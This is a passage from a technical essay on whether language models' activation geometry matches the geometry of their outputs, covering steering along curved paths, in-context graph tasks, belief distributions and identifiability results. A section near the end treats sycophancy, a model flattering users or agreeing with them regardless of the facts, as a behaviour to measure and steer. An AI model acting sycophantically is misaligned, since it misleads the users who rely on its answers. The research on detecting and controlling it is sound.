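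Using the whole vocabulary makes more directions visible, but most of them have very little effect. Wang and colleagues measured the effective rank of their metric, roughly the number of directions that account for most of its weight. In GPT-2 Small, this was between 2 and 17 percent of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. At the early and middle layers of the two larger models, it was below 0.2 percent of the 4,096 dimensions, or about eight directions, although they computed this within an approximation that keeps only 50 directions. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) likewise describes most directions as leaving the output unchanged, and calls a direction *v* "causally inert" if *Jv* = 0.

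*Shaped SAEs* (2026) separates directions with a strong average effect on later layers from "quiet" ones and cautions that the quiet ones may still hold semantic information. If part of the weekday curve lies in directions with little effect on the output, a search based on next-token probabilities will not find it.

Counts of inactive directions can measure different things. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) counted 57 to 63 active directions out of 4,096 in a Llama model, based on how activations vary over 200 prompts rather than on the Jacobian, and treated the rest as having no effect on the output. Activations from 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 directions, so more than 95 percent of the space would look inactive however the model used it.

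The two-coordinate example also assumes, for simplicity, that *b* has no effect anywhere. Cavanagh and colleagues point out that a direction with no effect on the output at one point may change it further along a path. The rank therefore gives the freedom near a point, but not the full set of activations that produce a given output.

### What else could shape the recovered path

Several choices in the search and its scoring affect how close the pullback path comes to the activation manifold, some favouring the shared-geometry hypothesis and others working against it.

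Starting from a straight line mostly makes a high score harder to reach. L-BFGS builds its steps from gradients, and the gradient is zero in any direction that never affects the loss, so the path keeps its starting values there. For weekdays, the loss measured only the outputs, so the improvement from 0.42 to 0.77 must come from directions that affect the outputs. This makes the weekday score the most convincing of the four.

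But the starting curve also helps the search, because it places both ends of the path at activation centroids. Other solutions may exist far from any natural activation, and a search that starts nearby and stops early is unlikely to find them. The "shortcut basin" suggests that such solutions do exist, since Wurgaft and colleagues needed a penalty to avoid it. A good rerun would start from many curves, including random ones and the arc that goes the other way around the week. The outputs would determine the path if every run converged on the same one, but if the runs ended on different paths with equally low losses, the published path would be only one of many that fit.

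The length penalty could favour the hypothesis more directly. Suppose the centroids lie on a circle and the principal components are measured from its centre. The straight line between two months passes closer to the centre than the circle does, and the penalty pushes it back out. On a flat circle, this push alone would turn the line into the arc, without information from the outputs. The penalty's weight is only 0.0005 for months and letters and 0.001 for ages, but its influence also depends on the length of the activation vectors. Running the search with the penalty and no output targets would give a fairer baseline than the straight line. The penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because the weekday path improved without it.

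The search for the pullback path uses only the 32 components along which natural activations vary most. This rules out over 4,000 directions in which the path could have left the natural activations. Wurgaft and colleagues present the restriction as a handicap because the manifold path uses 64 components, and the pullback path indeed cannot follow the curve through the other 32. Repeating the search in 32 random directions, or in all 4,096, would show how much the choice of subspace contributes.

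The score covers only some of the dimensions in which a path can still vary. A weekday manifold path consists of weighted averages of seven centroids, so it has at most six dimensions, and at least 26 of the 32 search dimensions are not scored. This hardly affects the straight line, which lies almost entirely in the scored dimensions, but the pullback path can vary in the others without lowering its score. If its spread there were 83 percent of its spread in the scored dimensions, including them would lower its score from 0.77 to 0.42, no better than the line. Rescoring the existing paths would be enough to check this. Publishing the final loss with each score would also help, because a path is informative only if its outputs match the targets.

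Wurgaft and colleagues ran a more direct test on their small video network by changing the targets. If the path had stayed near the activation manifold even when the targets did not follow the behaviour manifold, the constraints on the search would have to be responsible. Instead, the recovered path left the activation manifold when the targets took the most direct route through output space, and it returned as they moved the targets onto the behaviour manifold. With targets on the behaviour manifold, the recovered path was on average 0.29 from the activation manifold, compared with 2.22 for the straight line, and it was closer than the line for all 30 pairs.

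That result is weaker than it looks, because this network computes position probabilities from an activation's distances to 128 points on the activation manifold. Those distances are enough to determine the activation's 64 numbers locally, so searching for an activation that produces the probabilities of a point on the curve is almost the same as searching for the point itself. The experiment confirms that the search works when outputs determine activations, but not that a language model's outputs determine its activations. Running the same control on weekdays would be much more informative.

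### The exact metric on weekdays

Oozeer and colleagues instead looked for the shortest path under the pullback metric. For weekdays, they computed *J* exactly by differentiating through the last few layers of the model. They fixed the ends of each path at activation centroids, started with a straight line between them and adjusted the waypoints with L-BFGS. This took about three minutes per pair of days on one GPU, compared with 30 seconds for the encoder they had trained to reproduce Hellinger distances between outputs.

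The two methods gave nearly the same paths. The waypoints differed by an average of 0.2 percent of the distance between the endpoints, both paths had a naturalness energy of 0.0085, and a weekday was the most likely token at every waypoint. They reached the target day equally often. Oozeer and colleagues conclude that the encoder is a reliable substitute for the exact metric for weekdays.

Part of this agreement is automatic. Both paths end at the same centroid, which replaces the whole activation, so their results at the end must be identical. The intermediate waypoints would also agree if neither path had moved far from the straight line where both began. The ε term, set to 0.001, pulls towards that line, and its effect isn't necessarily small. If two centroids were 30 units apart, the term would give the path a length of at least √0.001 × 30, or about 0.95, even if the outputs never changed,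 while two output distributions are at most 1.41 apart in square-root coordinates.

The comparison again lacks a control in which a straight line replaces the whole activation. If that line also had an energy near 0.0085, the low energy would come from the injection rule and not from the metric. Results from other encoders also point to the injection rule. Oozeer and colleagues trained seven on output distances within the 64 components, and none steered weekdays any better than the straight-line baseline, so training on outputs was not enough by itself.

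Energy also does not measure where a path lies in activation space. Testing the reverse claim would require measuring how far the exact-metric path is from the spline and whether it is closer to the spline than the straight line is.

### Why the encoder skips most ages

Oozeer and colleagues used the encoder alone for the other three concepts. The encoder's results got worse as the number of possible answers grew. The table compares its energy with the better baseline's for each concept, and gives the share of intermediate values that became the model's top token somewhere along the path.

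| Concept domain | Energy, better baseline | Energy, encoder | Encoder compared with baseline | Intermediate values visited, encoder | Same, spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1011 | 0.0085 | 12 times lower | 63% | 37% |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.0456 | 2.4 times lower | 50% | 82% |
| Letters | 0.0232 | 0.0352 | 1.5 times higher | 28% | 59% |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.5308 | 2.8 times higher | 14% | 95% |

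The encoder still steered to the target. On ages, the target's probability at the end of the path was 0.79, compared with 0.14 for the baselines.

The encoder's outputs visited only 14 percent of the intermediate ages, but this is weak evidence against a shared geometry. A shared geometry predicts that the model will pass through the ages in order if its outputs follow the behaviour manifold, and the encoder's training doesn't require the outputs to follow it. The shortest route between two output distributions can skip everything in between, and its Hellinger length is at most 1.11. The encoder's outputs travelled 1.10 on average on ages, which is consistent with a fairly direct route.

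The training distances also contain little information about the order of distant ages. Because Hellinger distances saturate when the model is confident, 40 is about as far from 50 as from 90. An encoder that reproduces these distances perfectly would place most ages about equally far apart. The training loss weights nearby pairs more heavily, by a factor of exp(−0.1 *d*), but *d* is at most 1, so the weights only range from 0.90 to 1. With seven weekdays, a third of the pairs are neighbours, so the distances contain relatively more information about the order.

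The high energy on ages is harder to explain. Even halfway along the most direct route between two natural outputs, the Bhattacharyya distance to either end is at most 0.35. An average of 0.53 means that, for at least some pairs, the outputs strayed further than a direct route would take them or were already unnatural at the ends. This looks more like a fault in the encoder or the injection than a property of the model's geometry. The encoder for ages had to learn a 91-dimensional code from 1,000 training activations, about 11 per age, and Oozeer and colleagues trained it with only one random seed. They name insufficient training as a possible cause.

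Computing the exact metric for ages would help to separate these explanations. If its paths had much lower energy than the encoder's, the problem would lie in the encoder. If their energy was just as high, the encoder would be reproducing the metric correctly, and the problem would lie in the metric or the injection. In either case, skipped ages would be evidence against a shared geometry only if they still occurred when the targets followed the behaviour manifold, as in the search by Wurgaft and colleagues.

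## Harder cases: structure set by the prompt, graded beliefs and uncertainty

Weekdays, months, letters and ages all have an order that appears repeatedly in training text. A model could separately learn its activations and its outputs from that text, and the two would then match without either depending on the other. Researchers can reduce this worry by writing prompts that give familiar words an order they have never had.

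### A map made of unrelated words

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025; not the group that studied animals and mammals) placed ordinary words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a graph, such as a square grid where each word is linked to the words above, below and beside it. They took a random walk along the links and gave Llama 3.1 8B the list of words they reached, without describing the graph. To continue the list correctly, the model has to give a neighbour of the last word.

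With enough words in the list, each word's average activation took up a position that matched its place on the graph. On a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides by layer 26, as on the ring. To track this change, Park and colleagues used the *Dirichlet energy*,

E = Σ *Aᵢⱼ* ‖*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*‖²,

where *hᵢ* is the average activation for word *i*, and *Aᵢⱼ* is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly.

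The model might have copied a word that followed the current one earlier in the list. For a graph of *n* words, Park and colleagues estimated the success rate of such copying after *l* words as 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*l*. For the 25-word grid, this gives 64 percent after 25 words and 98 percent after 100. The model's accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster, which did not match this curve or a similar one that requires two earlier appearances.

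The layout of the activations may have a simpler cause than the accuracy does. Transformers often copy information about the previous word into the current position, and on a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour. Suppose ten words on a ring have equally different activations, and each activation is then replaced by half of itself plus half the average of its two neighbours' activations. The share of the variance that lies in the plane of the ring rises from 22 to 60 percent, so PCA would show a clear ring. This mixing would also lower the Dirichlet energy, even if no later layer used the result.

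Words that already have a strong order are harder to rearrange. When Park and colleagues placed the weekdays on a ring in a scrambled order, the calendar ring stayed in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model still learned to follow the new links in its answers, even though the calendar ring was the most visible shape in its activations.

### Steering on a grid and a cylinder

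Wurgaft and colleagues used the same task to test shapes with two directions, a 5×5 grid and a 9×9 cylinder. One direction of the cylinder closes into a loop of nine words, and the other has two ends. They gave Llama 3.1 8B walks of 2,048 words that never returned immediately to the previous word, and grouped the activations and outputs by the current word in the walk. On the cylinder, the model put over 80 percent of its probability on valid neighbours.

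A surface through the centroids requires a *thin-plate spline*, the two-dimensional version of the cubic spline. Of all the surfaces that pass through the centroids, it is the one that bends least, as measured by

∫ ‖∇²*f*‖²,

the total squared curvature of the function *f* that turns grid coordinates into activations. To close the cylinder, they repeated every centroid one full turn before and after its real position, so that the two edges of the surface meet. The coordinates are the true positions on the graph, so the experimenters supplied the whole layout in both spaces.

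Arc distances on the two surfaces correlated at 0.99 for both shapes. Straight-line distances between activations correlated with the behaviour arcs at 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder. The 0.99 correlations have the weakness described earlier, since distances on both surfaces grow with the number of steps regardless of spacing. The 0.81 is more informative because it comes from the 81 centroids alone, with no added points, and straight-line distances between activations do not depend on the coordinates.

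The outputs are harder to interpret because the model predicts the next word, not the current one. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, every step of the walk lands on the other colour, so two adjacent words share no possible next words. A perfect predictor's outputs for them would therefore have a Hellinger distance of 1. Away from the edges, two diagonal neighbours share two of their four possible next words, so their outputs would be only 0.71 apart. Two words separated by one other word in a straight line share one, so theirs would be 0.87 apart.

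In such outputs, a word is closer to its diagonal neighbours than to its direct ones. A surface drawn through the outputs in grid order would zigzag, but arc distances along it would still grow with the number of steps. Llama's imperfect predictions soften this pattern, so the straight-line distances between its outputs would show whether they form a grid. Wurgaft and colleagues report only arc distances for the outputs.

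The steering results do not depend on the isometry score. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation along one direction of the surface, the outputs moved through the grid in that direction and hardly changed in the other. The same was true on the cylinder. Steering along straight lines again made the outputs jump from start to finish. The evidence consists of plotted paths averaged over five prompts, and they did not calculate naturalness energies as they did for weekdays. But these experiments test the prediction that two directions can be controlled separately, which is impossible to test on a single curve.

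Wurgaft and colleagues take these tasks as evidence that a model's activation geometry constrains its behaviour. Training cannot have taught the model that "film" is next to "rain" on one particular grid, so it must compute both its activations and its answers from the prompt. This rules out a match learned in advance, but the two could still have a common cause inside the prompt, because a list of 2,048 words has its own statistics. Mixing neighbouring words could shape the activations while a separate copying mechanism shapes the answers. The steering experiments are better evidence against this possibility than the matching distances are.

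### Rings and trees by declaration

*Context Is King* replaces the random walk with a direct statement of the order. The prompt introduces a redefined calendar, lists the days in a scrambled order, and states that the normal order does not apply. The activations come from the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the network. The study correlates the distances between the day centroids with the distances on each of two rings, one in the stated order and one in the ordinary calendar order.

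It also tests what the model does with the stated order. While the model processes a question about one day, the researchers replace that day's activation with another day's from the same prompt, then check whether the model answers with the day after the replacement day. They repeat this with the ordinary calendar in the prompt. Guessing would be correct 14 percent of the time.

| Model | Fit to stated order | Fit to calendar | Answer follows the replacement, stated order | Same, ordinary calendar |
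|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | 0.87 | −0.03 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-12B | 0.81 | −0.03 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-E4B | 0.72 | 0.06 | 89% | 48% |
| Gemma-E2B | 0.60 | −0.06 | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen-27B | 0.67 | −0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-9B | 0.10 | 0.44 | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen-4B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 73% | 100% |

In the larger models, the order stated in the prompt almost completely replaced the calendar order, whereas in Park and colleagues' experiment the calendar order kept the top two components. Part of the difference arises because the researchers measured activations at different tokens, which can change the geometry they find. In Gemma-31B, the activation at the day's own token still followed the calendar order, but the stated order had taken over by the end of the sentence.

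In the smaller models, activations and answers can follow different orders. Qwen-9B's activations fit the calendar better than the stated order, yet 89 percent of its altered answers followed the stated order. The percentages come from the best layer for each model. In the smaller models this is an early layer, where replacing an activation is much like changing the word in the prompt. Even so, the model could answer using an order that was barely visible in the activations at that layer.

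Across all eight models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which hardly formed the stated ring, the fit to the stated order had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often a model named the next day correctly. Larger models tend to do better on both measures, which could produce this correlation even if the ring did not help with the answer. *Context Is King* acknowledges this and uses the correlation to check the distance measure, not to estimate the ring's effect.

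A rule stated in the prompt can also change the type of shape. When the same seven weekdays were arranged as a family tree, the ring disappeared and the activations were ordered by depth in the tree, with a correlation of 0.67 in Gemma-31B and 0.68 in Qwen-27B. But in larger trees of unrelated words, parents and their children were the farthest apart, although a single link joins them. The study does not claim that the activations reproduce the tree faithfully.

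The study uses *persistent homology* to tell rings from trees without choosing an order. This method joins every pair of points closer than a threshold, fills in every triangle whose sides are all joined, and gradually raises the threshold. For seven points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, a loop with a hole appears at a threshold of 0.87 and lasts until 1.95, when the triangles cover the hole. Scattered points produce only short-lived loops, if any.

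When the prompt stated a cycle of unrelated words, the longest-lived loop lasted 11.5 times as long as in random points for Gemma-31B and 8.4 times as long for Gemma-E2B. When it stated a tree, the figures were 2.0 for Gemma-31B and 4.7 for Qwen-27B. The contrast is clear for Gemma-31B, the only model with figures for both shapes, but Qwen-27B's 4.7 is hard to interpret without a figure for a cycle. Because there are so few points, *Context Is King* uses the test only to confirm its other results. Still, the test avoids the main weakness of the isometry score, because it doesn't use information about which word comes next.

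### A structure that is present but hard to use

A model whose activations form a clean ring may still fail to count steps around it. In *Context Is King*, the three models with clean results in the table always named the next day in the stated order. But on questions about one to six steps, Gemma-31B was right only 57 percent of the time and Qwen-27B 44 percent, although both were nearly perfect with the ordinary calendar. When the prompt made them work through the order one step at a time, they reached 100 and 99 percent. If a model could use distances around the ring directly, three steps should not be so much harder than one.

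In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in the random-walk task. They call a representation *inert* in a context if researchers can detect it but it plays no causal role in the response. They studied three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B on lines of 16 or 25 words and on 4×4 and 5×5 grids.

Their first experiment changed only where the walk appeared. In one condition, the model continued a walk that was already part of its own response. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply, a few formatting tokens later. Across 1,000 random word assignments for each model and graph, the models reliably named a valid neighbour in the first condition but struggled in the second, where longer walks did not help. Yet the activations during the walk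 matched the graph equally well in both conditions, and if anything slightly better in the second.

The second experiment tested whether the models could use the graph for a new task. After the walk, the model was given a few examples of a rule, such as "name the word two places below", and had to apply it to another word. The models got about 40 percent right on the 4×4 grid, whether the rule was one step or two, and generally did poorly elsewhere. For the one-step rule, about 40 percent is a weak result, because randomly picking a word that had appeared next to the given one would score 33 percent on that grid. The same strategy would score 31 percent on the larger grid and 52 to 53 percent on the lines.

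Some models scored over 75 percent on the 4×4 grid when the prompt listed every word with its coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main problem. Lepori and colleagues also found that the words' activations matched the graph less well in the examples than in the walk, so the layout had partly broken down by the time the model needed it. This fits the idea that the layout comes from mixing each word with the one before it, since the words in the examples no longer follow their neighbours. It would also fit the model having a real map during the walk but failing to carry it forward to the examples.

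Four reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the same rules. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy dropped sharply on grids, even though the two Gemini models were at ceiling when the prompt described the grid explicitly. Newer models have since overtaken all four, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

These results limit what we can conclude from the grid experiment. Wurgaft and colleagues had the model continue the walk immediately, the condition in which Lepori and colleagues' models succeeded. Steering with the walk in the user's message would be a stricter test. If the same surface still formed during the walk but the answers did not reflect it, the match between activations and behaviour would be specific to one way of prompting rather than a property of the concept.

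### Beliefs about a distribution

For weekdays, the spread of probability around the right answer comes from the model's uncertainty, but in a task from *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026), the spread is part of the correct answer. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a list of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. They treat these probabilities as the model's belief about μ and σ.

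With σ fixed at 100 and μ ranging from 300 to 700, the activations lay along a smooth curve. With μ fixed at 500 and σ ranging from 20 to 200, they lay along another. The outputs formed similar curves. This is a better setting for comparing distances than the weekdays, because two normal distributions with the same σ have an overlap of

exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (8σ²) ).

When σ = 100, the Hellinger distance is 0.18 between distributions with means of 300 and 350, and 0.93 between those with means of 300 and 700. The outputs themselves therefore have a graded structure. In the earlier weekday example, the distances varied much less, since even neighbouring days were 0.76 apart and all other pairs were close to 0.9.

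Sarfati and colleagues then steered the model from a mean of 300 towards 500. Their linear method added half the difference between the centroids for 700 and 300 to the activation, which is close to how engineers usually steer. This moved the mean but also made the distribution much wider. Steering along a spline through the centroids moved the mean and kept the standard deviation near 100.

This failure of linear steering is more informative than the weekday jump, which would occur even if each token's score changed at a constant rate along the straight line, as calculated earlier. Under the same assumption, two normal distributions with the same σ would blend into a normal distribution with that σ, centred halfway between them. The extra width must therefore come either from scores that change unevenly along the line or from model distributions with heavier tails than normal ones.

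The natural path between two beliefs depends on the context as well as the concept. Sarfati and colleagues also gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, followed by numbers with a mean of 700. The predicted mean moved quickly, but the predicted spread widened and took about 300 numbers to settle. So without any steering, the model left the curve for σ = 100 and passed through much wider distributions. An energy measured from that curve would classify this path as unnatural. After several switches in the same prompt, the transition became faster and more direct. A wide distribution halfway along a steering path is therefore not in itself a sign of damage.

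The effects of μ and σ on the activations are not independent. Sarfati and colleagues started from the activation at μ = 500 and σ = 100 and added the shift for a new mean and the shift for a new spread, but the predicted activations did not match the real ones. Controlling both values would require fitting a surface to many combinations, as Wurgaft and colleagues did for the grid. Several other models had similar curves, but all the experiments used numbers, where a concept with continuous values is easy to define.

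### A second direction for uncertainty

Wurgaft and colleagues found a possible counterpart of σ in the weekday task. They asked the larger Llama 3.1 70B to add up to 20 days, and computed separate centroids for additions of 1–5, 6–10, 11–15 and 16–20. At layer 70, each group formed its own circle of weekdays, and together the circles formed a curved, cylinder-like shape. The model was less certain with larger additions. Steering around any of the first three circles moved the answer through the days in order, and the outputs spread out more on each successive circle.

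They suggest that such a shape could be used to adjust a model's confidence. However, the groups differ in the size of the number as well as in uncertainty, so the second direction could represent either. Averaging could also contribute to the shape. Suppose each activation encodes the day the model is about to name, and for large additions the model is right 60 percent of the time and otherwise one day early or late, equally often. Averaging the activations for each correct answer would then produce a circle 15 percent smaller, even if every activation lay on the original circle.

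A better test would hold the day and the number constant and make the question harder in another way, for example with a misleading hint. If the direction tracks uncertainty, the activations should still move along it. Researchers could also steer along the cylinder instead of around it, which should spread out the probabilities without changing the most likely day.

### When the outputs do not name the concept

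In all these tasks, the next token is itself a value of the concept or a neighbour of one. The video network from the earlier sections, trained on a standard control problem called Mountain Car, shows what can go wrong when this is not the case. Because it outputs images, Wurgaft and colleagues had to construct its probability for position *b* from activations:

*p_b* ∝ exp( −‖*v* − μ_*b*‖ / 0.5 ),

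where *v* is the network's internal vector and μ_*b* is the point for position *b* on the activation manifold. The match between this "behaviour" and the activations is therefore partly built in.

For an independent measure, a program with no access to the network's activations would locate the car in each predicted frame. The behaviour manifold would then consist of the car's positions in these frames, including blurred frames where its position is unclear.

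Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts, raises the same problem for language models. The easiest way to get a single-token answer is to offer two options, A and B, one of which is sycophantic. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that steering could push models towards a particular letter. This push disappeared when the researchers steered only the model's turn. A small effect on sycophancy remained in two models, and the third, OLMo 3, showed no effect in the expected direction. A behaviour manifold built from the probabilities of A and B would have looked tidy but represented letter preference instead of sycophancy.

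The alternative is to judge whole answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* had another model rate open-ended answers from 0 to 100 for sycophancy and, separately, for coherence. A behaviour manifold could use such ratings as follows. Let P(*y*) be the probability that the model writes the text *y*, and let *g*(*y*) be the level of sycophancy that a grader assigns to it. The behaviour is then a distribution over levels,

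*bₖ* = Σ P(*y*) · [*g*(*y*) = *k*],

where the bracket is 1 if the text has level *k* and 0 otherwise. Hellinger distances between such distributions work as before. Incoherent answers would need a category of their own, like the "other" bin for weekdays.

Researchers can't sum over all possible texts, so they would have to estimate *bₖ* from samples, and sampling noise makes identical behaviours look different. The squared Hellinger distance between two samples of *N* texts from the same distribution over *K* levels averages about (*K* − 1)/(4*N*). With five levels and 20 texts per sample, two identical behaviours would typically appear to be a Hellinger distance of about 0.2 apart. With 1,000 texts, the distance would be about 0.03. A spline that passes through every centroid would add this noise to each step, so the arcs would look long even if the behaviour hardly changed.

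A single average rating is also limited because it reduces the behaviour to a point on a line. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in Gemma-3-12B, the rate of sycophantic answers changed almost linearly with steering strength. This is useful for control but does not show that the underlying geometry is straight, because movement along a curve can also raise a rate steadily. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) found low-dimensional maps in which sycophantic and non-sycophantic states occupy distinguishable regions, but this does not establish a path between them. A curve would require intermediate degrees of sycophancy with a stable order.

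Rating each answer on several attributes could reveal a curve. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) used texts with graded levels of sycophancy and measured seven attributes. Overt flattery, over-eagerness and positive sentiment rose sharply and then levelled off, while politeness peaked at the neutral level. The sequence of levels therefore bends when plotted in seven dimensions, and researchers could compare its shape with that of the activations for the same levels. The same approach would work for tone, using ratings for attributes such as warmth, formality and irony.

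It is also unclear whether sycophancy is one concept. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* compared agreeing with false claims and agreeing with opinions. In Gemma, the steering vectors for the two were similar, with a cosine of 0.84. In Llama 3.1 8B, each type of sycophancy varied much more with its own vector than with the other. The rate of factual sycophancy varied by 22 percentage points with the factual vector and 11 with the opinion vector. The rate of opinion sycophancy varied by 59 points with the opinion vector and 19 with the factual vector. A single curve through both types might suit Gemma but misrepresent Llama.

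The activation side also needs new definitions. For a weekday question, the obvious place to intervene is the last token before the answer. An answer of 200 tokens has 200 such places, and each steered token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the right object may be a movement over a manifold or a combination of several shapes, rather than a point on a single curve. A first experiment could avoid some of these difficulties by steering only at the last token of the prompt and grading the complete answers.

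## Whether outputs determine the shape of activations

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that an approximate isometry connects the activation manifold to the behaviour manifold. A model can answer well without such an isometry, even though it computes its outputs from its activations. Two networks can give identical outputs for every input while the distances between their activations differ greatly.

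### Stretching the activations without changing the outputs

Suppose a layer passes the activation *h* to the next layer, which multiplies it by a weight matrix *W*. Now replace *h* with *Ah*, where *A* is any invertible matrix, and replace *W* with *WA*⁻¹. The result of the multiplication is

(*WA*⁻¹)(*Ah*) = *Wh*,

exactly as before, so nothing later in the network changes. The distances between activations do change, unless *A* only rotates, reflects or scales the whole space evenly. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, states this as a proposition: behaviour does not determine a unique Euclidean geometry for activations.

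For example, four activations could lie on a circle of radius 1, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). If *A* stretches the first axis tenfold, the circle becomes a long ellipse, and the next layer then shrinks that axis back.

| Pair of points | Chord before | Chord after | Arc before | Arc after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite, on the stretched axis | 2 | 20 | 3.14 | 20.3 |
| Opposite, on the other axis | 2 | 2 | 3.14 | 20.3 |
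| Neighbours | 1.41 | 10.05 | 1.57 | 10.2 |

Before the stretch, the two pairs of opposite points were equally far apart in a straight line, but now one pair is ten times as far apart as the other. The arc distances between the points have all grown by the same factor, about 6.5, because the four pieces of the ellipse between neighbouring points are mirror images of each other. If the outputs for these four points lie evenly around a loop, the isometry score is therefore 1 both before and after the stretch.

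Seven evenly spaced days lack this symmetry, but the correlation based on arcs along the ellipse still falls only from 1 to about 0.91, while the correlation based on chords falls from 0.99 to just over 0.5. A stretch that has no effect on the outputs can therefore produce a gap between the two correlations, which Wurgaft and colleagues treat as a sign that straight lines are the wrong measure.

The steering experiments are less vulnerable to a change of coordinates. A linear map turns straight lines into straight lines, and it turns the spline through the old centroids into the spline through the new ones if the intrinsic coordinates stay the same. If steering replaces the whole activation, both paths produce the same outputs as before, with the same naturalness energies. The *R*² of a pullback path does change, because it depends on distances. So the finding that curved paths give more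 natural outputs than straight ones would hold under any linear change of coordinates, but the finding that distances match would not. A nonlinear map that later layers undo could also bend the straight lines.

Llama's design limits the argument somewhat. Before a layer reads the residual stream, it divides the activation by its root-mean-square size, and a stretch changes that size by different factors for different activations. New weights alone cannot compensate for this, so the stretched network needs an extra step to undo the stretch before the division, which a rotated network does not need. One could argue from this that Euclidean length has a real role in Llama, but that conclusion would come from the architecture rather than the model's answers.

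### What identical outputs fix at the last layer

A quantity inside a model is *identifiable* if the outputs determine it. For the last layer, there is an exact result. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models of the form

P(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp( *f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*) ),

where *f*(*x*) is the final activation for the text *x*, and *g*(*y*) is the unembedding vector for the token *y*. Language models have this form. Suppose two models with final activations of the same dimension give every token the same probability after every text, and that the activations and unembedding vectors of one of them vary in every direction of the space. Then there is an invertible matrix *A* such that *f*(*x*) = *A f*′(*x*) for all texts. *All or None* (2024) extends the analysis to models that do not meet the condition on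 directions or differ in dimension.

The outputs therefore determine the final activations up to the kind of stretch described above. They determine whether three activations lie on a line and whether one is halfway between the other two, but not whether Monday's activation is closer to Tuesday's than to Thursday's.

Even this much requires the complete output distribution for a wide range of texts. The eight probabilities in the weekday experiment contain far less information. At layer 28, the remaining layers could undo nonlinear changes as well as linear ones, so the outputs constrain the activations less there than at the end of the network.

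Real models never have identical outputs, and the theorem does not extend to outputs that are merely close by the usual measure. That measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*),

which is 0 for identical distributions. Nielsen and colleagues prove that it can be as small as one likes while no linear map comes close to turning one model's activations into the other's.

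Their construction is easy to adapt to weekdays. Each day has an unembedding vector of length 30, the seven vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, and the final activation is a vector of length 1 that points towards the correct day. In the first model, the days are in calendar order around the circle, while in the second, days that are two apart sit next to each other, so Monday's neighbours are Saturday and Wednesday. Both models give the correct day a probability above 0.9999, and the KL divergence between their outputs is only about 0.001. Longer unembedding vectors would make it smaller. But no linear map takes every day's activation in the first model to the same day's activation in the second.

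The two models do differ in their logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities. When the answer is Monday, Tuesday's logit is 11 below Monday's in the first model and 57 below it in the second. Both gaps make Tuesday very unlikely, so the difference hardly affects the KL divergence. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves that a distance based on logits avoids this problem. If two models are close by that distance, their final activations must be close to linear maps of each other. The bound on how close also depends on the unembedding vectors.

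Something similar happens in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and some performed about equally well but had very different activations. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar activations, so increasing width may reduce the problem, but the outputs still don't guarantee similar activations.

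### Why the Fisher metric is special

Distances between outputs do not have this ambiguity, because changing the coordinates of a hidden layer leaves the probabilities alone. One still has to choose a way of measuring them. The *Fisher–Rao distance* is the length of the shortest path between two distributions under the Fisher metric, Σ (d*pᵢ*)² / *pᵢ*. It equals

d(*p*, *q*) = 2 arccos( Σ √(*pᵢqᵢ*) ),

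and for similar distributions it is nearly proportional to the Hellinger distance.

The case for this metric comes from a theorem by the statistician Nikolai Chentsov. Suppose a model writes "Monday" with a capital 70 percent of the time and without one 30 percent of the time, whatever the question. Counting the two spellings separately adds no information about which day the model believes is correct, so a good measure of distance should give the same result either way. If Monday's total probability *p* changes by d*p*, the Fisher metric gives

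(0.7 d*p*)² / (0.7*p*) + (0.3 d*p*)² / (0.3*p*) = (d*p*)² / *p*,

the same as without the split. Ordinary squared distance gives 0.58 (d*p*)² instead of (d*p*)². Chentsov proved that, up to a constant factor, the Fisher metric is the only smoothly varying metric that remains the same under all such splits.

The proof starts from the uniform distribution. All outcomes are equally likely, so relabelling them cannot change the metric, which must therefore be a multiple of the ordinary squared distance. Other distributions reduce to this case. For example, splitting the first outcome of (2/3, 1/3) into two halves gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), where the metric is already known. The same method works whenever the probabilities are rational, and continuity extends the result to all other distributions.

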